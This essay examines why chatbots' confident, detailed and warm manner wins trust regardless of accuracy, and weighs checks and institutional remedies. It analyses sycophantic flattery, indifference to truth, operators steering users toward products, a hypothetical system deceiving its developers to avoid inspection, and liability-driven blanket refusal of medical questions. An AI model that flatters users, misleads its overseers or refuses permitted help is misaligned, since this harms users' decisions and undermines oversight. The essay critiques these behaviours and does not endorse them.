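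Generative systems also weaken the penalty for being confidently wrong. A family doctor who bluffs may lose several patients, because they talk to one another. When a chatbot gives one user a wrong answer in a private conversation, the user may never find out, and even if she does, her discovery barely affects the reputation of a company that answers millions of other people the same day.

### Two systems with the same manner

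Perhaps none of this matters if the systems are usually right. A doctor whose confidence is justified does not exploit her patients by showing it, and the systems of 2026 are far more accurate than those used in most of the experiments.

Two systems could answer in exactly the same manner, sounding equally sure, patient with follow-up questions and concerned for the user, but differ in accuracy. If system A is right 99% of the time and system B 60%, then over 1,000 questions A makes 10 mistakes and B makes 400.

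If the knee patient doesn't know which system she is using, and thinks each equally likely, the chance that an answer is right is the average of 99% and 60%, or 79.5%. It is still 79.5% after she has noticed the confident tone, asked five follow-up questions and felt much better, because both systems would have given her the same experience. If that experience nevertheless persuades her to accept every answer, she will do well with A but badly with B. Her trust in A would be deserved only by luck, since she would have trusted B just as much.

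A defender of the cues can point out that she is also choosing between chatbots and other sources. Suppose nine in ten answers in this polished style come from A and the rest from B, so about 95% of them are right, while answers on a health forum, in rougher prose, are right 70% of the time. The style is then decent evidence that an answer is correct, because it indicates which kind of source wrote it. This may be why many people trust chatbots after using them for a while. But the evidence is fragile, because anyone on the forum can paste a mistaken opinion into A, ask for a more professional version, and post the result.

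The example may also describe one system answering two kinds of question. For Allan Brooks, ChatGPT may have been close to A on recipes and was certainly worse than B on his formula, but its manner was the same for both. Tao's unsolved problems are similar, because a tool may be almost perfect on textbook exercises and usually wrong about open questions while sounding equally certain about both. Making the system more accurate on average doesn't remove this difficulty if people respond by asking it harder questions.

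The patient could tell A from B much better by checking a few answers than through any amount of conversation. A would get five in a row right 95% of the time, and B only 8%. But she would have to check answers of the kind she needs, because five correct recipes would be very little evidence of accuracy about knees.

So these cues can appear in accurate answers without being a reliable sign of accuracy. The premise that systems produce them whether or not the answer is right is too strong if it means that wording never reflects a model's uncertainty. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were right somewhat more often than its answers overall. The premise is close to true for depth, because a model can add depth to almost any answer.

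### What training and competition reward

To explain why chatbots behave like this, Bjarnason argued that the people who rate their answers are badly paid, seldom know the subject and have no time to check facts, so they must be ranking answers "almost entirely" on tone and sentence structure. He also thought that a reward model could reward text only for sounding accurate. Later work supports a weaker version of this explanation, since the raters in Sharma and colleagues' data also tended to prefer truthful answers, and developers can bypass raters where a computer can check the answer.

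Competition can correct what training gets wrong when mistakes are obvious, because customers have reason to leave a company whose chatbot misleads them. A programmer finds out within minutes if the chatbot's code crashes, and can switch to a rival. But the knee patient who has an unnecessary operation may feel better a year later and recommend the chatbot to her friends. Even if she feels worse, she won't know how she would have done with exercises. Companies can therefore compete for patients like her on manner rather than accuracy, which they can't do for programmers.

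The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge worries about the same pressure. Futurism's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports that, in an interview with *The Guardian*, he criticised companies for presenting AI in a very human-like way. He would prefer something like the computer in an early episode of *Star Trek*, which replied in a robotic voice that it had "insufficient data". But Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated high-confidence advice as much more useful than low-confidence advice, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to an adviser that flattered them. A company that was alone in adopting Wooldridge's proposal might therefore lose users to its rivals.

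However, OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, despite some embarrassment. Companies evidently respond when users notice flattery and mock it in public. But such corrections remove crude flattery and leave the kind that users mistake for good judgement, so they may improve accuracy less than they appear to.

### How much users discount

Most people have heard that chatbots make things up. Reinecke and colleagues note that students say they know this, and that in some cases they would have done better academically if they had trusted the output more. If users are already suspicious, the argument fails at its last step, which requires them to trust the output.

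Reinecke and colleagues answer that students generally don't know how often the errors occur, so their trust may have little to do with the real rate. They also predict that as chatbots become more human-like, people will trust both their errors and their correct answers more. The evidence they offer for this is about older technology. For example, people who think of Amazon's Alexa in human terms tend to trust it more, though the causation could run either way. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to trust in an adviser's capability, which counts against the simplest version of the prediction.

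A more basic problem is that general suspicion is the wrong remedy, because it doesn't show people which answers are wrong. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a cautious user treats every answer as 75% likely to be right. She trusts the system too little overall and will sometimes reject good advice, but when she acts on a wrong answer, she has trusted that answer too much. In most of the studies, people were poor at telling wrong answers from right ones, while their average trust could be too high, too low or about right, depending on the system and the questions. The experiments therefore support this kind of failure better than the idea that everybody believes whatever a chatbot tells them.

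The conclusion that systems gain trust "regardless" of accuracy therefore goes too far. Users trust a system less after they notice its errors, and it can lose them to competitors when they trace errors to it. But when users can neither check an answer nor learn how it turned out, as is often the case with medical, legal and personal advice, their trust in a system depends little on its accuracy.

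### Whether exploitation requires intent

Someone may accept the argument and still object to the word "exploitation". What a con man does to his victim counts as exploitation because he knows what he is doing, and a language model may not know or want anything.

Biologists use the word "exploitation" without implying intent. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and males that try to mate with them carry away pollen and get nothing in return. Earlier orchids that resembled wasps more closely left more descendants, so the wasp's mating instinct explains the shape of the flower. In the same sense, a chatbot exploits its users if it learned its manner from the approval of people who couldn't judge its answers. Bjarnason had this kind of exploitation in mind, as a by-product of training. He thought it extremely unlikely that the industry had planned the effect, and suggested that developers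 had fooled themselves too. He quotes an account of an astrologer who had doubts about astrology but carried on because his clients found his readings amazingly accurate. The astrologer began to understand what he was really doing only after a client was delighted with a horoscope he had cast incorrectly.

The claim that the effect is accidental becomes less plausible over time. In 2023, a developer could plausibly say that nobody had foreseen it. A developer who has since read the research on sycophancy, and still selects models mainly by how much users like them, knows roughly what that will produce. This is not the same as intending to deceive, but people are ordinarily held responsible for harms they foresaw and could have prevented.

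An operator (a business that deploys a model in its own product) can also exploit users deliberately. A company that sells artificial knees could instruct its chatbot to be warm, answer every question at length and steer patients towards surgery. The persuasion experiments show that models can follow such instructions effectively, at least when the aim is to change political opinions or elicit small donations. A patient's usual defence is to ask who profits, but the conversation may give her no hint that the company has instructed the chatbot.

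A system might also use the cues to pursue its own aims. It might, for instance, assure its developers that it had fixed a fault because a thorough inspection would obstruct some goal it had. The experiments on confidence, explanation and reassurance described above don't show this, and most could not have. A model that misleads evaluators after training may simply have learned which answers earn approval. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to vary whether a false reassurance served the supposed aim while holding its appeal to the listener constant. If the model misled people only when doing so helped the aim, approval would no longer explain its behaviour.

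The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better ratings might fix a problem that arises as a by-product of training, but they would not change the knee company's instructions. Disclosure rules or liability would be more useful there. Better ratings might also fail to correct a system with its own aims, because it could give the raters exactly the answers they wanted.

### Is it bullshit?

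Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what kind of speech a chatbot produces. Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of what he believes is true to lead people away from it. The bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it has the effect he wants.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) apply this idea to language models. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination" because "hallucination" suggests that a model normally perceives the world and has briefly misperceived it. Bjarnason also dislikes "hallucination", because it makes the system seem like a person and excuses its errors. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, produced without concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience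 about what the speaker is trying to do. They think ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether it makes sense to credit the system with intentions.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) turned Frankfurt's idea of bullshit into an index that compares what a model asserts with what it internally treats as likely. The index is high when the two are unrelated and low when they are closely related, even if the model reliably asserts the opposite of what it treats as true. This fits Frankfurt's view that liars pay attention to the truth. They report that RLHF raised the index. Their method treats a model's internal probabilities as its beliefs, which is a convenient but disputable assumption.

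The term fits some of the evidence well. Steyvers and colleagues found that models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but that their explanations conveyed hardly any of it to users. The term fits less well when developers train a model on problems with checkable answers. If a model produces a proof because training rewarded valid proofs and penalised invalid ones, the truth has shaped its output, whether or not the model cares about anything. The same system could therefore closely resemble Frankfurt's bullshitter when a user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister, but resemble it less when she asks for a proof.

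Calling a system a bullshitter doesn't settle how far to rely on it. A system that is right 99% of the time would still be right 99% of the time if it turned out to be completely indifferent to the truth.

### Does it count as testimony?

A related dispute is whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony, the philosophers' term for telling someone something. If it does, the knee patient might be entitled, on Burge and Foley's view, to believe it unless she has a reason not to. Otherwise, she needs evidence that it is reliable, as she would with an unfamiliar instrument.

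On one view of testimony, a speaker's word is valuable only as evidence. A surgeon's statement is worth believing to the extent that surgeons' statements tend to be true, just as a thermometer's reading is worth believing if the thermometer is accurate. Whether a chatbot can testify then matters little, because a patient needs only its record on questions like hers. On another view, a speaker who tells someone something also takes responsibility for its truth, and the listener may hold it against her if it is false. A chatbot can produce the words "I'm certain" but has no reputation of its own to lose. Vullioud and colleagues argued that confidence is believable because it commits the speaker. On this view, the chatbot's confidence sounds like a commitment but binds no one, unless the company accepts responsibility for the answer.

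Critics of this view can reply that people quote books by dead authors, whom nobody can question or hold to account, while a chatbot at least responds when a reader asks what it meant. But those authors risked something when they put their names to their claims, and a chatbot that explains its earlier answer may be composing a new justification.

People can supply the missing assurance by taking responsibility for the text themselves. The rheumatologist might ask a chatbot to explain the exercises, check the explanation against what she knows and send it to her patient, who can then rely on her judgement. But if she sends it unread, the patient will still reasonably assume that a doctor vouches for every sentence, because the text and the signature are the same.

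## Checks that do not depend on how a source sounds

Suppose a chatbot tells the knee patient that a certain injection relieves pain in 70% of people with torn cartilage. It cites a 2019 trial and says the treatment is safe. It sounds confident, explains as much as she wants and is kind about her pain. She needs a check that passes right answers more often than wrong ones, even when both sound equally expert.

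Many tests of expertise depend on how a source sounds. In *AI makes skeptical reading more important*, Cai lists signs of real expertise in writing, such as acknowledging trade-offs, stating where a claim stops applying and understanding opposing views. A chatbot can supply all of these on request, and Cai mentions that the list came partly from talking to language models. A more useful sign on the list is making surprising predictions that could turn out false, because a chatbot can write such predictions but can't make them come true.

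### Checks that a fluent system can fail

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. The patient can build one for her chatbot by asking it questions whose answers she already knows, but these questions have to be comparable to the one she cares about. Questions from a hospital leaflet are probably too easy, because the web is full of similar leaflets. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions about small visual details in films, which online text seldom mentions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered these correctly, but all three failed the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

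A short test can also miss a high error rate. A system that is wrong 14% of the time will answer 20 questions in a row correctly about once in 20 attempts. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, the patient would need about 300 correct answers in a row.

A prediction is a good check only if someone writes it down beforehand and it would probably fail if the claim were false. Suppose a chatbot recommends an injection for a patient's knee and predicts that the knee will be better in three months. If 75% of knees improve after an injection that works and 60% improve after one that doesn't, improvement is only 1.25 times as likely when the injection works, so her recovery would be weak evidence that it did.

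Tracing a claim to its source works better here because it immediately exposes an invented trial. In *Science at LLM Speed*, Meiklejohn discusses a system that had to attach its claims to passages from real documents. He argues that this helped because readers could check whether a passage supported the sentence, but warns that a real paper can still be misunderstood or cited for more than it showed. Readers also have to open the document, and most participants in the experiment with the fictional system Theta never clicked a link.

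An independent expert can catch errors that the patient wouldn't know to look for. Her opinion is most useful if she forms it before reading the chatbot's answer. So the patient could ask the rheumatologist what she thinks of injections for this knee, and mention the chatbot afterwards.

### Asking the same system, or another one

If she asks the chatbot whether it is sure, its reply is weak evidence, because it can say yes to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. If it backs down, it may only be responding to her doubt. More detail is also weak evidence unless she can check it elsewhere, as she could with the trial's results for patients given a dummy injection.

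A user's earlier messages can also distort the reply. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' mistakes carried over into the system's replies, which made both its advice and the users' final results worse. Asking again in a new conversation, without her earlier messages, avoids this problem and can also expose inconsistent answers. Kim and colleagues describe a participant who rejected ChatGPT's answer after noticing that it answered simple questions inconsistently.

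The value of a second opinion depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. In the table, the chatbot's answer has an 80% chance of being right before she asks anyone else. All the figures are invented.

| Second opinion | Agrees with a right answer | Agrees with a wrong answer | Chance the answer is right if it agrees | Chance if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, "Are you sure?" | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
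| Same system, new conversation | 95% | 65% | 85% | 36% |
| A different system | 85% | 45% | 88% | 52% |
| A doctor who has not seen the answer | 90% | 15% | 96% | 32% |

Different companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models are likely to make some of the same errors. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but disagreement is a good reason to check further. Allan Brooks escaped his delusion after Gemini contradicted ChatGPT, but when The New York Times later gave Gemini part of his earlier conversation with ChatGPT, Gemini endorsed his supposed breakthroughs. Good experiments on whether a second model's opinion helps ordinary users make better decisions are hard to find.

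### What the checks would cost the patient

The chatbot's answer about injections could be wrong in several ways. The trial may not exist, or it may have studied arthritis instead of torn cartilage. Perhaps 70% of patients did improve, but so did 65% of those given a dummy injection. The injection may also be unsafe with the blood thinners she forgot to mention. The costs and results below are rough guesses.

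| Check | Cost | Trial does not exist | Trial of another condition | Dummy did nearly as well | Unsafe with her tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether it is sure | 1 minute | Unlikely to catch | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Ask another system afresh | 10 minutes | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if she lists her tablets |
| Look up the trial | 30 minutes | Yes | Probably | If she looks for a comparison group | No |
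| Ask a pharmacist | 15 minutes | No | No | No | Usually |
| Ask the rheumatologist | A fee or a long wait | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |

She could learn how far to trust the chatbot on knees in general by asking it ten test questions, which would take perhaps an hour. This would be useful if she plans to keep asking it about knees, but it would not directly reveal any of these errors.

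A check is worthwhile if the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the check reveals the error, times the loss avoided, is worth more than the time and money spent on it. If the answer is 20% likely to be wrong, looking up the trial catches half of the errors, and a useless injection costs £400, then half an hour of reading saves her an average of £40. Checking with the pharmacist is even more worthwhile, because a serious bleed would be far worse than wasting £400. The chatbot's tone should affect this calculation only if it changes the chance of error. But people tend to check confident advisers less, as the experiment with strangers' weights showed.

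### Whether warnings, feedback and training help

Few users will do all these checks unprompted, so researchers have tried to make them more careful. But people who learn to reject wrong answers may also reject right ones. The table gives results from three experiments.

| Measure | Accepted wrong advice, without / with the measure | Accepted right advice, without / with the measure |
|---|---|---|
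| Disclaimer asking users to verify | 56% / 44% | 66% / 71% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 56% / 38% | 66% / 52% |
| Advice that implies the answer without stating it | 56% / 37% | 66% / 58% |
| Pay for accuracy, plus feedback | 80% / 58% | 88% / 92% |
| Short text about ChatGPT | 56% / 49% | 81% / 63% |

The first three rows come from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Its 400 American participants received advice from GPT-4o on hard logic questions, and half of that advice was wrong. They answered alone first, and the figures count only cases where the advice differed from that answer. The disclaimer gave the best balance between following right advice and resisting wrong advice, but none of the three measures significantly improved participants' accuracy. On a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, none of them improved that balance.

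Whether the other two measures help depends on how often the chatbot is right when it disagrees with the user. On these figures, highlighting would cause more bad decisions than it prevented if the chatbot were right in over 56% of disagreements. For implied answers, the threshold is 70%. These thresholds are rough, because the drops in acceptance of correct advice could be due to chance.

The disclaimer in this experiment did change behaviour on the logic questions, so *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) understates its effect when it cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But participants saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last. Stronger warnings are not necessarily better. In experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, described in TRR 318's *Do warnings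 help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, people classified images with increasingly bad AI advice. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Labels that identify text as AI-written may also do little, since flattery convinced people about equally whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback worked better. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had 450 people solve puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. People could consult an AI chat, which was sometimes wrong. Half of them earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table's figures cover the puzzles where people opened the chat. The half who got pay and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others and followed right advice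 slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still got only 46% of puzzles right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and the knee patient will rarely get feedback so quickly.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested payments without feedback, which helped less. Their participants could always answer "I don't know", and the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when its advice appeared automatically. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised that 1% to only 7%. In another experiment without payments, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. People who see an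 answer apparently stop asking themselves whether they know enough to give one.

Making a judgement before seeing the advice therefore seems sensible, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that committing to a judgement first reduces overreliance more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. It also cites an experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients, and three measures meant to make them think harder did not reduce the AI's influence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that such measures can make people defer more, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often find the most effective ones frustrating. Bo and colleagues' participants all decided first, but without further help they still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time.

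The last row of the table comes from Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave maths puzzles to 36 Estonian students in their final year of school, along with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. These students accepted fewer wrong answers than the others, but the difference could easily be chance. They also accepted fewer right answers, and that difference was statistically significant. Students who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only 32% of the time.

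The study is very small, and longer training may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Koyuturk and colleagues' training made the system less likely to mirror users' mistakes, though it still sometimes did. But Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

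Relying too little on a source is sometimes the larger problem. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz questions. In 14.6% of cases, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, while in 4.1% they followed an incorrect one. This may be because ChatGPT was right more often than wrong, but a general warning against trusting it would still have targeted the rarer mistake.

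### Whether varied explanations help

A system could offer several kinds of explanation in case one misleads. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) studies highlighted passages, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and argues that no single form is enough for every task.

A chatbot can defend the same wrong answer in three different forms, so its three explanations don't give the knee patient three independent opinions. Having several forms helps if one makes the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The patient could check a highlighted line from the trial, showing how many people improved in each group, in a minute. An essay on how the injection is meant to work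 would take longer to read and wouldn't show whether it works.

### A procedure for people who think they have made a breakthrough

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a LessWrong guide by a writer called eggsyntax, turns several of these checks into a procedure for people in Allan Brooks's position. It begins with warning signs, including a chatbot's confirmation of the discovery after a long conversation, no previous peer-reviewed work in the field, and assurances that the user is not crazy.

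The first step is to show a written summary of the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation switched off. The user should decide beforehand how much weight to give the verdict. The guide's prompt leaves out whose project it is and has the model assess whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether the author might be one of the people who have been fooled. The guide also warns users not to take a critical verdict back to the original chatbot, which may talk them out of it.

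This step takes little effort and removes the long history of agreement and the information about what Brooks hoped to hear, which probably did most to mislead him. However, a verdict is informative only if the model rates good and bad work differently. The prompt mentions people who have been fooled, which may bias the model towards criticism, or may not make it critical enough. When one reader tried the prompt on a speculative essay about ageing, Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay "excellent and insightful", while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty.

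The second step is to state a specific, measurable hypothesis, publish what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. This is the strongest part of the procedure, because fluent writing can't change the result. The guide exempts pure mathematics, but Brooks also claimed that his formula could break encryption. He could have tested this by asking a stranger to encrypt a sentence and then trying to recover it.

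A commenter on the guide objects that much real science doesn't fit this pattern, since researchers also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment and find simpler explanations for known results. The author largely agrees, but worries that people who have been fooled would use any exception to excuse themselves. The author's caution is reasonable for a first screening, but an idea that fails the second step isn't necessarily worthless.

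The third step is to write the shortest possible version, report the tests the claim passed and ask other people for feedback. Experts can catch errors that the first two steps miss, but they receive far more claimed breakthroughs than they can read, so their silence is weak evidence for or against any particular one.

The knee patient could adapt the first step by opening a new conversation, describing her case without revealing which treatment she wants, and asking for the best arguments for and against the injection. For the second step, she would have to rely on other people's trials, because she can't run a trial on one knee.

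### What institutions can supply

An organisation could ask a chatbot 300 test questions about knees, which no patient will do, and publish the result for everyone. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) cites such a test of specialist legal research tools, including Lexis+ AI. The tools gave false information or misrepresented a real source between 17% and 33% of the time. A client whose chatbot has cited three cases could use these figures to decide whether to pay a lawyer to read them. The figures apply only to the versions tested, so someone has to repeat the test as the tools change.

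Developers already publish benchmark scores, but everyday users may not know what 85% on a standard test means, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which suggests plain summaries of expected performance. Error rates by subject would be better, since a good average can hide a bad record on injections. The legal figure came from an academic journal, so universities and research funders probably paid for it. Companies have little reason to pay for tests that might embarrass them unless customers or regulators demand the results.

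Drug regulation is one model for independent testing. Drug companies usually pay for trials of their own products and recover the cost through prices, but a regulator decides what evidence is good enough. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI systems with public money, though it focuses on serious risks such as cyberattacks rather than everyday medical advice. An independent tester of medical answers would have to keep its questions secret, or developers could train their models on them.

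Liability makes someone pay when advice proves wrong. Surgeons and lawyers commonly carry insurance against such claims, and their patients and clients fund that insurance through fees or taxes. Companies can also be liable for what their chatbots say. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

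That passenger could prove his loss because the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot. A patient who has a useless injection may never learn that the advice was wrong, so liability gives companies the least incentive to fix the errors that are hardest to notice. Liability may also make companies too cautious. If a company could lose a lawsuit over a wrong medical answer but earned nothing extra for a right one, it might have its chatbot refuse all medical questions, and patients would go back to asking strangers on health forums.
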